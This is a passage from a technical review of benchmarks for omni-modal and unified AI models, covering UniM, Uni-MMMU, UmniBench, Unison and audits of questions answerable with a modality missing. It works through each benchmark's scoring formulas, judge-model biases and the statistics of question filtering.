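| Answer open questions about images | 1 | Accuracy in percent; BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of two texts, from 0 to 1 |
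| Answer other questions in writing, about video, sound or several media together | 9 | Accuracy in percent |
| Generate and edit images | 1 | WiScore from 0 to 1 for generation; VIEScore from 0 to 10 for editing |
| Generate video | 1 | A judge model's ratings from 1 to 5 |
| Answer a spoken question about an image or video aloud | 2 | Word overlap between the transcript and a reference answer; speaker similarity; both out of 100 |
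| Produce speech that suits a person in an image or video | 2 | Identity consistency out of 100; language quality, on which the best score was 3.85 |

The suite therefore has nine measures on at least four scales. On the task of speaking for a person in an image, Qwen3-Omni scored 58.8 for identity and 3.69 for language quality, and an average of the two would mean nothing. Jiang and colleagues don't calculate an overall score. (General-Level, another framework, sorts models into levels instead.)

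The results also have large gaps. No model has scores for both image generation and speech generation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has no scores on the four speech tasks. The suite covers any-to-any ability, but the models tested were specialists and partial generalists, each scored only on the tasks it could do.

For the speech tasks, Jiang and colleagues rewrote existing questions in conversational language and had a speech synthesiser read them in 20 voices. For the questions meant to require several modalities, they tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with all the modalities and then with one removed, and kept the questions on which both models did much worse after the removal.

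GPT-5 also judged the open answers, including its own. On the open questions about images, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy by its own judgements, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest BERTScore, which involves no judge. This doesn't prove that GPT-5 favoured its own answers, and Jiang and colleagues report correlations above 0.9 between its judgements and those of three experts, but using a separate judge would have ruled out that possibility.

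Jiang and colleagues conclude that all the omni-modal models did markedly worse on questions that combine modalities than on the corresponding single-modality tasks. The video results support this, since six models lost between 14 and 27 points, but three of seven models scored higher on the combined image questions. The image questions also differ in format, since the plain ones are open and the combined ones are multiple choice. In image generation, the best unified model, Emu3.5, had a WiScore of 0.67, close to the best dedicated system's 0.69.

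### Scoring an answer that mixes media

*UNIM*, by Li, Guo and colleagues, extends coverage to seven modalities: text, images, audio, video, documents, code and 3D models. Its 31,026 items come from 30 subject areas. Both the question and the answer can include several files placed within running text. In one item, the model receives a video about watercolour painting and must produce an illustrated tutorial on painting a blue butterfly.

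Coverage is uneven, with audio in 80.5% of items and images in 73.9%, but code in only 2.6% and 3D models in 1.4%. People designed 41 combinations of input and output and wrote five examples for each template. GPT-5 mini then produced more items in the same pattern, and reviewers checked and revised them.

A similar item about the kitchen clip might ask for a short story with two pictures and a recording of the bark. No standard measure can compare such an answer with a reference that contains different pictures and a different bark, so UniM converts both to text. One model describes each picture, another describes each sound, and the descriptions replace the files. A judge model then rates from 1 to 5 how well the two texts match in meaning. The rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the correctness score $SC$.

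The quality score $GQ$ comes from the files themselves. UniM uses a different measure for each modality, such as a test of how natural an image looks or how noisy a recording is, and averages the results. It combines the two scores as

$$\text{combined score} = SC \times \big(\eta + (1-\eta) \times GQ\big),$$

with $\eta = 0.7$. Suppose the kitchen story is mostly right, so that $SC = 0.8$, but its pictures are grainy and the bark crackles, so that $GQ = 0.5$. The combined score is

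$$0.8 \times (0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5) = 0.8 \times 0.85 = 0.68.$$

Perfect quality would raise this to 0.80, and the worst possible quality would lower it to 0.56. Quality can therefore only lower the correctness score, by at most 30%. A beautiful answer with entirely wrong content scores zero, but could score 0.3 under WiScore.

UniM also scores structure by counting files of each type. Suppose the reference has two pictures and one recording, and the model returns one picture and no recording. On pictures, the model has 100% precision and 50% recall, for an F1 of 67%. It gets 0% on recordings, so its strict structure score, the average of the two, is 33%. UniM separately judges coherence, which is how well the parts of the answer fit together in content and style.

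Many models can't accept all seven modalities, so UniM reports a supporting rate, the share of items whose inputs the model can accept. The absolute score covers only those items, and the relative score is the absolute score multiplied by the supporting rate. On general topics such as food, sport and tourism, the model MIO had an absolute combined score of 21.2 and a supporting rate of 71.7%, so its relative score was 15.2. Because the rate covers only inputs, a model that can accept audio but can't produce it still has to attempt items that require a recording, and it loses marks for the missing file.

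Li and colleagues compared three any-to-any models with UniMA, a system that they built themselves. These are the results on general topics:

| System | Combined score, absolute | Combined score, relative | Coherence, absolute | Strict structure, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyGPT | 17.9 | 17.2 | 43.6 | 12.5 |
| NExT-GPT | 4.4 | 3.4 | 28.1 | 2.2 |
| MIO | 21.2 | 15.2 | 60.0 | 3.3 |
| UniMA | 62.2 | 62.2 | 69.8 | 71.3 |

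MIO's answers were fairly coherent but mostly wrong. The three any-to-any models did about as badly on the easy items as on the hard ones, so UniM's difficulty levels are of little use for assessing them. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and two of them can't accept several files of the same type, so the testers had to join the files. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a current any-to-any model could do.

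UniMA is a chain of separate models that turns the inputs into text, plans an answer, checks the plan, and passes instructions to generators such as GPT-Image-1 and Sora 2. The planning matters most for structure. In a test on 600 clear-cut items, removing the planning steps cut UniMA's strict structure score from 52.7 to 16.4, but lowered its combined score only from 85.1 to 72.9.

### What the captions leave out

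The judge in UniM receives captions instead of the images and audio themselves, so it can't assess anything the captions omit. If a generated picture shows the child with six fingers and the caption reads "a child looks up", the correctness score won't change. The quality measure may also miss the extra finger, because it measures image distortion, not anatomical errors. The same captioner describes the reference, so a detail it omits from both captions has no effect on the correctness score. The Omni-Cloze results showed that omissions are common.

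UniMA shares some of these blind spots. According to the supplement to *UNIM*, the scorer uses GPT-5 mini to describe images and documents, Qwen3-Omni for sound and video, and PointLLM for 3D models. UniMA uses the same three models to read its inputs. If Qwen3-Omni tends to miss a faint bark, UniMA will leave it out of its plan, and the scorer may leave it out of its description of the reference. Another system that included the bark could then lose marks for an unsupported detail.

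Shared models are unlikely to explain UniMA's whole lead, because its relative lead is even larger on the strict structure score, which uses only counting and no captions. The combined score also correlated at 0.974 with human ratings of 1,080 outputs. Li and colleagues chose $\eta$ using those same outputs, which normally inflates the correlation, but $\eta$ values of 0.6 and 0.8 gave almost the same result.

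### Tasks that need both skills

MME-Unify has 4,104 items and was an early attempt at coupled tasks. Most of it tests understanding and generation separately, with material from 12 existing datasets. The rest consists of five tasks that require both text and pictures:

- solving a riddle and drawing the answer;
- explaining an edit and carrying it out;
- counting the differences between two pictures and drawing them;
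- adding auxiliary lines to a geometry diagram and solving the problem;
- finding a way through a maze and drawing the maze after each move.

To score a model's picture without a judge, Xie and colleagues prepared one correct image and several wrong ones for each item. The encoder CLIP compares the picture with all of them, and the picture counts as correct if it is closest to the correct image. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but the standard is low. In the riddle about China's national treasure, a badly drawn panda passes if it looks more like a panda than a bear. In geometry, the candidates differ by only a line or two, which CLIP may barely detect.

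Each coupled task has two scores, the average of text accuracy and picture accuracy, and the share of items on which both are right. A model that gets 60% of the texts and 40% of the pictures right averages 50%, but the share with both right could be anything from 0% to 40%. Only that share requires both skills on the same item, yet the overall ranking uses the average. The ranking also averages the coupled tasks with the separate tests of understanding and generation, which make up two thirds of the total. Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 45.6, followed by MIO-Instruct with 37.2.

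*Uni-MMMU* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that MME-Unify still tests understanding and generation largely in isolation. Its own 885 items cover eight types of task, designed so that one step logically depends on the other. In mazes, sliding puzzles, jigsaws and geometry problems, drawing should help the model reason. In the other four types, reasoning should help it draw, because it has to work out the result of a physical, chemical or biological process before showing it, or read graphics code before drawing what the code describes.

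Uni-MMMU scores the text and the pictures separately, so good reasoning can't make up for a bad picture. For mazes and sliding puzzles, a program reads the colour of each square in the model's picture and checks it against the correct state. Judge models score most of the other tasks. The best system, GPT-4.1 calling a separate image generator, averaged 44.1. It gave the complete correct path through 18.1% of the mazes but drew every step correctly in only 0.7% of them. In the jigsaw task, the model chooses between two pieces, so chance is 50%. Four of the six unified systems scored between 43% and 53%.

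Zou and colleagues also tested whether the intermediate step helps. The next table compares one skill alone, the full system using its own intermediate step, and the full system given a correct one. "One skill alone" means GPT-4.1 without drawings in the first five rows and the image generator without GPT-4.1's reasoning in the last two.

| Task | One skill alone | Own intermediate step | Correct intermediate step |
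|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, right piece | 78.0 | 80.0 | 98.0 |
| Maze, share of moves right | 56.1 | 49.0 | 68.1 |
| Maze, whole path right | 9.4 | 18.1 | 24.8 |
| Sliding puzzle, whole solution right | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Geometry solution | 16.4 | 17.1 | 27.8 |
| Science, final picture | 55.4 | 61.8 | 84.0 |
| Graphics code, shapes and colours | 81.5 | 83.6 | 83.7 |

Zou and colleagues' conclusion that even imperfect intermediate steps significantly improve accuracy is too strong for most of these tasks. The gain is clear for complete maze paths and fairly clear for science pictures. In geometry it is 0.7 points, or about one item, since tasks average around 110 items each. In the maze, the share of correct moves fell.

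Correct intermediate steps helped much more, so a good drawing or explanation improves results on these tasks. Some of that help may come from revealing part of the answer, since a correct picture of the maze shows a position on the right path.

Some of the tasks can also be done without drawing. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39.3% of the sliding puzzles by reasoning in text alone, while no unified system solved more than 2.4%. A low score on such a task may therefore reflect weak reasoning more than a poor connection between understanding and generation. RealUnify, UniG2U-Bench and GapEval test that connection more directly.

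### Letting a model grade its own pictures

Uni-MMMU and UniM both rely on outside judge models. *UmniBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that such judges can be expensive, and that a unified model already has the understanding needed to judge pictures. UmniBench therefore has the model under test answer questions about its own images.

Each of the 533 cases has three stages. In a case about predators, the model might first draw a lion and a zebra with specified features. It then edits the picture so that the lion hunts the zebra and the lion's mane turns red. Finally, it replaces the lion with an elephant and has to work out that the two animals would now live together peacefully. After each stage, the model answers three questions about the latest picture, and its score is the share of correct answers.

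Bagel-Think came first with 77.9%, just ahead of Ovis-U1 with 77.5%. The average score of the eight unified models in the paper's main table fell from 85% in the first stage to 69% in the second and 56% in the third. Each stage starts from the picture made in the previous one, so a model that failed to draw the lion properly has little chance of replacing it properly. The decline therefore doesn't show that the later reasoning is harder in itself.

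The obvious objection is that the grading is circular. Let $g$ be the share of requested details that a model draws correctly, and $u$ the share of those that it then reads correctly. Let $b$ be the share of wrongly drawn details for which it still gives the expected answer. Then

$$\text{expected score} = g\,u + (1-g)\,b.$$

A model with $g = 0.8$, $u = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$ scores 0.74, and so does a model that is worse at generation, with $g = 0.6$, $u = 0.9$ and $b = 0.5$. The second model scores as high because its errors sometimes cancel out, as when it draws an orange mane and then calls it red.

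Liu and colleagues reply that the questions and expected answers come from the prompts and that people checked them, so the model doesn't decide what is correct. Many details also contradict common sense, like the red mane, so that a model can't answer from general knowledge. These measures make lucky answers less likely, but they don't help if a model both draws and sees the same colour wrongly.

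Their best answer is that testers can swap in other models. Liu and colleagues assessed image generation alone by having Qwen3-VL answer the questions and a separate editing model make the changes. They tested two unified models both ways. The first stage involves no editing, so its scores can be compared directly. On average, neither model graded itself higher than Qwen3-VL did. UniPic2 scored 85.3% when it graded itself and 85.6% when Qwen3-VL graded it, while OneCAT scored 83.3% and 84.8%.

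This is reassuring, but it covers only two models and the easiest stage. The swapped-test results may also contain errors. Janus-Pro's score in each stage is exactly the same whether it is tested on understanding pictures or generating them, which looks like a copying mistake. GPT-4o ranks third in the paper's main table with 76.5%, but would rank fifth with the 73.7% listed on the project page, *Unified Understand and Generation Model Oriented Omni-dimensional Benchmark*.

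Liu and colleagues also compared the scores with 24 volunteers' ratings of how well the pictures matched the prompts. The correlation was 0.83, so self-grading tracks human opinion fairly well overall. Their claim that the method is immune to data leakage is less convincing, because a developer could still train a model on the published prompts and answers.

### Why consistent errors score zero

In *Unison*, Liu, Shuai and colleagues (2026) split the link between understanding and generation into four dimensions and wrote 2,169 samples to test them. They trained a separate model to judge the results and checked its agreement with people on 231 samples.

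The first dimension is internal consistency. A model answers questions about a picture, such as how many people are in it. It then draws its own picture from a caption of the original, and the judge answers the same questions about the new picture. The model gets a point for each question where the two answers match.

The exception is agreement based on a false premise, which Unison scores as zero. If the original shows five people but the model counts six and also draws six, its understanding and generation agree, but it gets no credit. Liu and colleagues call this spurious consistency and argue that it is meaningless. Without the rule, a model could earn full marks for making the same mistake every time.

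The rule also changes what the score measures. If only correct agreement counts, the score is simply the share of questions on which a model both reads and draws correctly. If its reading errors and drawing errors were unrelated, that share would equal the product of the two accuracies, and it nearly does:

| Model | Reads correctly | Draws correctly | Product | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
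| TokenFlow | 93.0 | 47.1 | 43.8 | 44.5 |
| D-DiT | 86.5 | 65.0 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
| BAGEL | 96.0 | 82.5 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.6 | 86.3 | 85.1 | 84.7 |

The same holds for all 15 models that Liu and colleagues tested, with differences of no more than two points, so the consistency score adds very little to the two separate scores. D-DiT's higher consistency score than TokenFlow's is nearly all due to its more accurate drawing, although Liu and colleagues suggest that its design integrates the two skills better. Shared mistakes, such as seeing and drawing six people, might be better evidence that a model uses the same internal representation for both skills, but the zero rule discards them.

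In the second dimension, understanding guides generation. The model has to mark the region that an instruction refers to and then edit it. The score averages the quality of the edit with the overlap between the marked region and the correct one. UniWorld did well at finding the region (63.4) but badly at editing it (26.4), and its average of 44.9 doesn't show whether finding the region helped with the edit.

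In the third dimension, generation guides understanding. In one task, the model sees a cube unfolded into a flat pattern and must work out what colour the top face will be after folding. It draws the folded cube before choosing among four options. GPT-5.2 chose correctly 44.8% of the time. Of the 13 open models, only BAGEL beat the 25% chance level, with 28.2%. The others probably fell short because many of them failed to give a usable answer.

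Liu and colleagues take a unified score below the average of the understanding and generation scores as a sign that the drawing did harm, and a score above that average as a sign that the drawing helped. But they define the unified score as that same average, so it is unclear what a difference between them means.

The fourth dimension is mutual enhancement. In one task, a model edits a picture, checks the result against the instruction, writes a correction and tries again, for up to five rounds. In a related task, it finds and repairs mismatches between a picture and its caption. Gemini 3 Pro scored 71.4 on this dimension and GPT-5.2 70.2, while the best open model, OmniGen2, scored 47.7.

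GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score (71.3), followed by Gemini 3 Pro (69.8) and BAGEL (53.2). Newer models have since replaced the first two. Seven of the 13 open models have no overall score because they lack generation results in the last three dimensions.

Liu and colleagues conclude from the fourth dimension that unified models can improve themselves without outside help, and they cite OmniGen2's 47.7 as a significant gain. But that figure is a final score, which a model could reach on its first attempt without improving afterwards. The claim depends on the difference between the first round and the last, which Unison defines as its measure of improvement.

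## Can the questions be answered with a modality missing?

Many of the questions can be answered with a modality missing. *OmniReasoning* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus scored 57.85% on WorldSense and 68.76% on Daily-Omni without any sound, although the designers of both suites meant the questions to require sight and sound together. Three groups audited these suites in 2026, and their estimates of the share of WorldSense questions with such a shortcut range from about 15% to 72%. Much of the disagreement comes from how each group treated lucky guesses.

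### One right answer in 16 tries

The largest audit is in *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* (StepFun-Audio Team, 2026). The team gave each question and its pictures to Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking, a model that doesn't accept sound, and had it answer 16 times with settings that let its answers vary. They removed every question the model got right at least once and released the rest as OmniClean.

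The filter kept 3,620 of the 12,037 questions in seven suites, or 30%. OmniClean has 8,551 questions in total because it also includes two suites that the team kept in full. The seven include IntentBench, which asks about people's intentions and emotions, and Video-Holmes, which asks about short suspense films. Each cell below gives a model's score on all the questions and then on the retained ones.

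| Suite | Questions kept | Qwen3-VL, no sound (the filter) | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3-Omni, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily-Omni | 237 of 1,197 | 54.6 → 1.8 | 46.9 → 27.5 | 51.5 → 31.8 | 57.7 → 31.2 | 70.7 → 42.6 |
| IntentBench | 660 of 2,689 | 57.4 → 20.2 | 44.1 → 29.6 | 51.1 → 31.6 | 57.4 → 32.5 | 65.4 → 36.4 |
| Video-Holmes | 885 of 1,837 | 44.7 → 33.0 | 28.7 → 24.4 | 31.4 → 27.4 | 42.4 → 40.9 | 53.6 → 46.3 |
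| WorldSense | 875 of 3,172 | 40.6 → 1.9 | 37.2 → 24.9 | 40.3 → 24.3 | 43.8 → 23.8 | 51.3 → 27.7 |
| OmniBench | 417 of 1,142 | 35.7 → 3.2 | 37.6 → 27.1 | 43.1 → 32.1 | 48.3 → 33.0 | 54.9 → 32.2 |
| UNO-Bench, multiple choice | 228 of 1,000 | 32.3 → 4.2 | 27.3 → 21.4 | 30.5 → 24.8 | 41.1 → 29.2 | 52.2 → 37.6 |
| OmniVideoBench | 318 of 1,000 | 29.3 → 2.1 | 35.8 → 27.7 | 33.7 → 29.3 | 38.5 → 32.9 | 39.0 → 31.3 |

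The order of the four omni-modal models changes on four suites. On Daily-Omni, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B moves just ahead of Qwen3-Omni. On WorldSense, the bottom three models reverse their order. Qwen3-Omni overtakes its long-reasoning version on OmniBench and OmniVideoBench, and on OmniVideoBench Qwen2.5-Omni-7B also overtakes the 3B model. Each reversal involves at most about ten questions, so chance could explain them all.

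It is clearer that the gaps between models shrink. The best and worst of the four were 14 points apart on all of WorldSense but only four points apart on the retained questions. The StepFun team also found that scores on the retained questions correlated much less strongly with the models' separate vision and audio skills than the full scores did. But with only four models, all scoring near chance, the correlation would probably be weaker whatever the questions tested.

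The choice of questions also affects how much a model seems to improve with training. After the team trained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B further, partly by reinforcement learning, its score rose by 11.5 points on all the UNO-Bench questions but by only 0.6 on the retained ones. On OmniVideoBench, its score rose by 1.5 points on all the questions but fell by 6.7 on the retained ones. The training may have mostly improved the model's use of pictures, but this follows only if the retained questions are the ones that need sound.

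### What the filter removes

Suppose that a model without sound has probability $p$ of answering a question correctly on any one try. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 16 tries is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}.$$

If the picture gives no help, a model guessing among four options has $p = 0.25$, and its chance of being right at least once in 16 tries is $1 - 0.75^{16} \approx 0.99$. The filter would therefore remove the question 99% of the time, even though the answer depends entirely on the sound. It would almost always remove the question about what the child does after the bark too, because a model that rules out one option and guesses among the other three would get it right at least once 99.8% of the time.

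If Qwen3-VL had guessed at random on four-option questions, only about 120 of the 12,037 would have survived the filter. Thirty times as many survived because models don't guess evenly and often pick the same wrong option nearly every time. A question that a model has a 2% chance of answering correctly on each attempt survives 72% of the time.

This explains why the filtering model scores only 1.8% to 4.2%, far below chance, on five of the seven filtered suites. The StepFun team scored it in a fresh run, but the filter had already selected the questions that this model reliably gets wrong. If every value of $p$ were equally likely beforehand, the expected success rate after 16 straight failures would be 1/18, or 5.6%. The low scores therefore come from the selection and don't show that the questions need sound.

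A related model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, scores about as badly on four of those five suites, which suggests that related models tend to choose the same wrong options. The omni-modal models in the table also come from the Qwen family, so the filter may lower their scores more than those of other developers' models. Other benchmarks have a similar problem. *HumanSightBench* (2026) uses models to screen out easy questions about pictures, but it is unknown how much those models overlap with the ranked ones or how the overlap affects the rankings.

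Some of the retained questions probably need sound and have a picture that suggests a wrong answer. In others, the vision model may misread the picture. Some may have a wrong reference answer, so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong all 16 times. Faulty questions can be a serious problem. *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (2026) reports a human audit in composed image retrieval, where a system searches for a picture using an example image and a requested change. Of 4,741 queries that had no single-modality shortcut, only 1,689 were fully valid.

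The filter also does not screen out questions that a model can answer from the sound alone, and Daily-Omni has many of them. The StepFun team warns that its retained questions may not all depend on sound. The filter probably made the opposite error more often, since many of the questions it removed may well depend on sound.

Video-Holmes is puzzling. The vision model failed each of its 885 retained questions 16 times, then answered 33.0% of them correctly in the scoring run. A question with a one-in-three chance of success would survive 16 tries only about once in 600, so luck can't explain this. The model's 44.7% on the whole suite implies about 55% on the removed questions, so the filter did little to separate what the model could answer from what it couldn't. (On Daily-Omni, the same calculation gives 68% on the removed questions, against 1.8% on the retained ones.)

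The two runs on Video-Holmes probably differed, perhaps in the prompt or in how often a program could read the final answer, although the team reports using the same video processing and answer checker. IntentBench has a milder version of the problem. The large share of retained Video-Holmes questions does not establish that there is less visual leakage, although the team takes it as a sign of that. On those questions, Qwen3-VL without sound beats Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with sound by 33.0 to 27.4.

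### Three figures for the same suite

*OmniReasoning* reports ordinary accuracy instead, for a stronger model. Besides its scores on WorldSense and Daily-Omni, Qwen3.5-Plus scored 44.90% on OmniVideoBench and 60.43% on JointAVBench without sound. Its OmniVideoBench score is higher than the one Gemini 2.0 Flash had achieved with sound. A suite that seems to need sound at release can therefore seem to need it less as models get better at using pictures.

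The paper describes these scores as the share of questions that "remain answerable without audio", which overstates the problem because some right answers are guesses. After the correction for blind guessing, the share that Qwen3.5-Plus could answer is 44% on WorldSense, 58% on Daily-Omni and 27% on OmniVideoBench. The paper also compares it with Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, which received the audio and scored 4.9 to 15.8 points higher on the four suites. The two models may differ in other ways, so these gaps can't be attributed to audio alone.

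Hu and colleagues report much lower figures in an appendix to EvaOmni. They tested two models on each kind of input (text alone, text with sound, and text with silent video) and ran each model twice. A question passes only if all four answers are right, which would happen 0.4% of the time by random guessing. On WorldSense, 14.4% of questions passed with text alone, 14.2% with sound and 15.7% with video. The figures for Daily-Omni were 28.4%, 25.6% and 29.4%.

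This rule nearly eliminates luck, but it counts a shortcut only if both models can use it reliably. With sound alone, Qwen3-Omni answered 46.0% of WorldSense questions correctly in both of its runs. Audio Flamingo 3, a model for understanding sound, did so for 20.7%, and the two sets overlapped on only 14.2% of the questions. The choice of models also distorts comparisons between inputs. On Daily-Omni, more questions appear to be answerable from text alone than from text with sound, which the questions themselves can't explain. The likely reason is that Hu and colleagues ran the text-only test on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Flash, which are much stronger than the two models they tested with sound.

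By this criterion, anywhere from 15.7% to 44.3% of WorldSense questions could be answerable from at least one of the three inputs. The share could be well above 15% because different questions may pass with different inputs.

The shortcuts vary. One WorldSense question asks how many instruments are in a video that plainly shows two people playing violins. Another asks for a swimmer's time at an earlier world championship, which a model may remember from training. A third asks for the right order of steps in testing a fuel pump, which a model can work out from common sense.

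The next table compares the three rules for deciding that a question is answerable without sound.

| Audit | Rule | Chance that a blind guesser passes | WorldSense | Daily-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun team | One model is right at least once in 16 tries | 99% | 72.4% | 80.2% |
| *OmniReasoning* | One model is right in an ordinary test | 25% | 57.9% | 68.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | Two models are right in both of two runs | 0.4% | 15.7% | 29.4% |

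The models differ too, but the rule has a large effect by itself. Qwen3-VL answered 72.4% of WorldSense questions correctly at least once in 16 tries, but 40.6% in an ordinary run. For a strong model, the most useful estimates are the guess-corrected figures of 44% for WorldSense and 58% for Daily-Omni. These are probably a little high, because models guess better than chance.

### Questions written to need both

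*OmniReasoning* introduces a new suite, OmniReasoningBench, in response to these findings. Gemini 3.1 Pro describes the sound and the pictures of each video separately, with timestamps. Qwen3.8 then writes questions whose answers depend on a chain of evidence from both. One question asks for the gap between a mother's birth year and the year engraved inside a ring. The model has to hear the mother's age, see the date on a calendar, work out the birth year and compare it with the engraving.

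A screening model then attempts each question with the text alone, with sound, with silent video, and with both sound and video. The question is kept only if the model answers correctly with both and incorrectly in the other three cases. If the model guessed at random in those three cases, a four-option question that needs both would pass all three checks only 42% of the time. Losing good questions matters less here than in OmniClean, because an automated process can write more.

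The suite has 1,150 questions. For 750 of them, half multiple choice and half open-ended, the answer is in the video. The other 400 require the model to apply something from the video to a new case, such as using a fishing contest's scoring rules to add up another team's catch.

*OmniReasoning* tests the 750 questions with a single-modality oracle, which counts a question as solved if a model answers it correctly from either the sound alone or the picture alone. If joint input only let a model answer some questions from the sound and others from the picture, its score would not be expected to beat the oracle's.

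| Model | Format | Sound only | Picture only | Oracle | Both together | Lead over oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Multiple choice | 22.7 | 14.9 | 32.3 | 42.7 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Multiple choice | 26.1 | 22.4 | 41.9 | 51.7 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Multiple choice | 20.5 | 19.7 | 37.1 | 53.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Open | 9.9 | 6.9 | 16.3 | 41.9 | 25.6 |
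| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Open | 14.7 | 7.5 | 20.8 | 46.9 | 26.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Open | 12.3 | 9.1 | 20.3 | 46.9 | 26.7 |

Joint input beats the oracle by 9.9 to 26.7 points. The lead is smaller on multiple-choice questions, at least partly because the oracle gets two chances to guess. Random guessing would score 44% under the oracle's rule, compared with 25% in a single run. The open questions are therefore the better test, and joint input leads on them by about 26 points for all three models.

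Some of that lead may come from the screening, which selected questions that a model got right with both inputs and wrong with less. Most of the single-modality scores on multiple-choice questions are below chance, as expected from this selection. The result is still much stronger evidence than a drop in one model's score when the sound is missing. Some questions do have shortcuts, since the oracle solves 16% to 21% of the open ones. Adding a second input can also make a model miss questions it could otherwise answer. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus answered 212 questions correctly only when it had both inputs, but with both it missed 77 that it had answered correctly from one.

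The evidence is weaker for the 400 questions that go beyond the video, because the oracle comparison doesn't cover them. Kimi K3 scored 50.8% without sound on the multiple-choice questions in this group, while the long-reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni scored 46.4% with sound. Many of these questions may depend more on general reasoning than on hearing.

In September 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest overall score, 57.6%, just ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash at 57.1%. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 44.8%, and the best existing open model, MiMo-V2.5, scored 44.6%. Training Qwen3-Omni on questions from the same automated process raised its score from 33.2% to 42.5%. It also gained 12.8 points on OmniVideoBench, so the model had learned more than the style of the new questions.

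Hu and colleagues had people write EvaOmni's 1,027 questions and used models to screen them. If a model could reliably answer a question from the text, sound or video alone and give a plausible reason, the annotators revised the question. By the four-run rule, only 1.8% of the final questions are answerable from the text alone and 1.0% from the sound alone, but some of the same models were used for both the screening and the audit. MiMo-V2.5 provides a better check because it was used for neither. It scored 30.0% with sound alone, 26.8% with video alone and 56.8% with both.

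### What a fair test of necessity would need

A fair test has to separate shortcuts from lucky guesses without requiring every model to agree. The StepFun team could change its rule to remove a question only if the model gets at least nine of the 16 tries right. Random guessing would reach that threshold less than 1% of the time on a four-option question. The team already recorded how many tries succeeded on each question, so it could apply the new rule without running the model again.

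Changing the order of the options also helps, because some models favour a particular letter. *ASTERISM* (2026) audits questions that are meant to need several images. It first removes those that four models from different families all answer correctly from one image under every rotation of the options. Two stronger models then examine the remaining questions and can catch shortcuts that the first four missed. A person settles their disagreements. Across 19 benchmarks with 32,688 questions, one image was enough for 21.2% of the questions and the text alone for another 3.0%.

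A graded score would be more informative than a single cut-off. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), which examines questions about traffic videos, measures how easily a model can answer each question from the text and subtracts how much the video helps. A stricter threshold on the result removes more questions that can be answered through shortcuts, but leaves a smaller set. Publishing the score for each question would let other researchers choose their own threshold.

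The test should remove the sound, then the picture, then both, and use strong models that the benchmark won't later rank. It should also compare each model's scores on the same questions with and without the missing input. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) does this with 273 human-verified questions and gives confidence intervals for the changes in score. Auditors would need to repeat the test as models improve.

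People also have to check that each question has a correct answer and that sight and sound together are enough to find it. Automatic diagnosis can't replace this check. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) compared two automatic methods with human labels on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures. The better method correctly classified 129 questions that the other got wrong, but it misclassified 68 that the other got right.

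Even if many models fail to answer a question from the picture alone, the picture may still contain a clue that a later model could notice. Testers could also ask some people to answer with the sound off and others to answer from the sound alone. If people can tell what the child does after the bark only when they have both picture and sound, the question probably needs both.

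## Does a correct answer show which evidence the model used?

A correct answer does not by itself show which evidence the model used, even when the question needs both sight and sound. A model that missed the bark in the kitchen clip could guess that the child looks up and get the same mark as a model that heard the dog. Researchers have tried to find out more by asking the model to point to its evidence, changing the evidence to see whether the answer changes, or presenting the same content in another modality.

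### Asking the model to point to its evidence

Hu and colleagues designed EvaOmni to collect evidence along with answers. Its questions cover 392 videos, each one to 12 minutes long. For each question, annotators marked the stretches of sound and picture that support the answer. A model has to choose an option and give start and end times for its evidence, separately for sound and picture.

Two scores combine the answer with these times. The coverage score counts how many of the annotators' segments overlap at all with the model's:

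$$\text{coverage} = \frac{s}{2}\left(\frac{A_{\text{hit}}}{A_{\text{all}}} + \frac{V_{\text{hit}}}{V_{\text{all}}}\right)$$

Here $s$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $A_{\text{all}}$ and $V_{\text{all}}$ are the numbers of marked audio and visual segments, and $A_{\text{hit}}$ and $V_{\text{hit}}$ are the numbers that the model's intervals touch. The bottleneck score is stricter. It uses the intersection over union (IoU), which is the time that the two sets of intervals share divided by the total time that they cover together, and takes the lower value of the two modalities:

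$$\text{bottleneck} = s \times \min(\text{IoU}_A, \text{IoU}_V)$$

Suppose a model answers correctly and gives 10 to 20 seconds as its evidence in the sound, where the annotators marked 10 to 14. The intervals share 4 of the 10 seconds they span, so the IoU is 0.4. For the picture, the annotators marked 30 to 40 seconds and the model gives 38 to 48. These intervals share 2 of 18 seconds, for an IoU of 0.11. The coverage score is 1, because the model's intervals overlap both marked segments, but the bottleneck score is 0.11, the lower of the two IoUs. A model could get a coverage score of 1 on every correct answer by naming the whole video as its evidence.

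| | Accuracy | Coverage | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 96.8 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.4 | 70.8 | 35.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 61.4 | 43.0 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 58.2 | 45.7 | 14.4 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 56.8 | 48.4 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 25.2 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest of the 24 models on all three measures. Wrong answers count as zero on both evidence scores, so they account for part of its shortfall. When it answered correctly, it touched 89% of the marked evidence on average, but the lower IoU averaged only 0.44.

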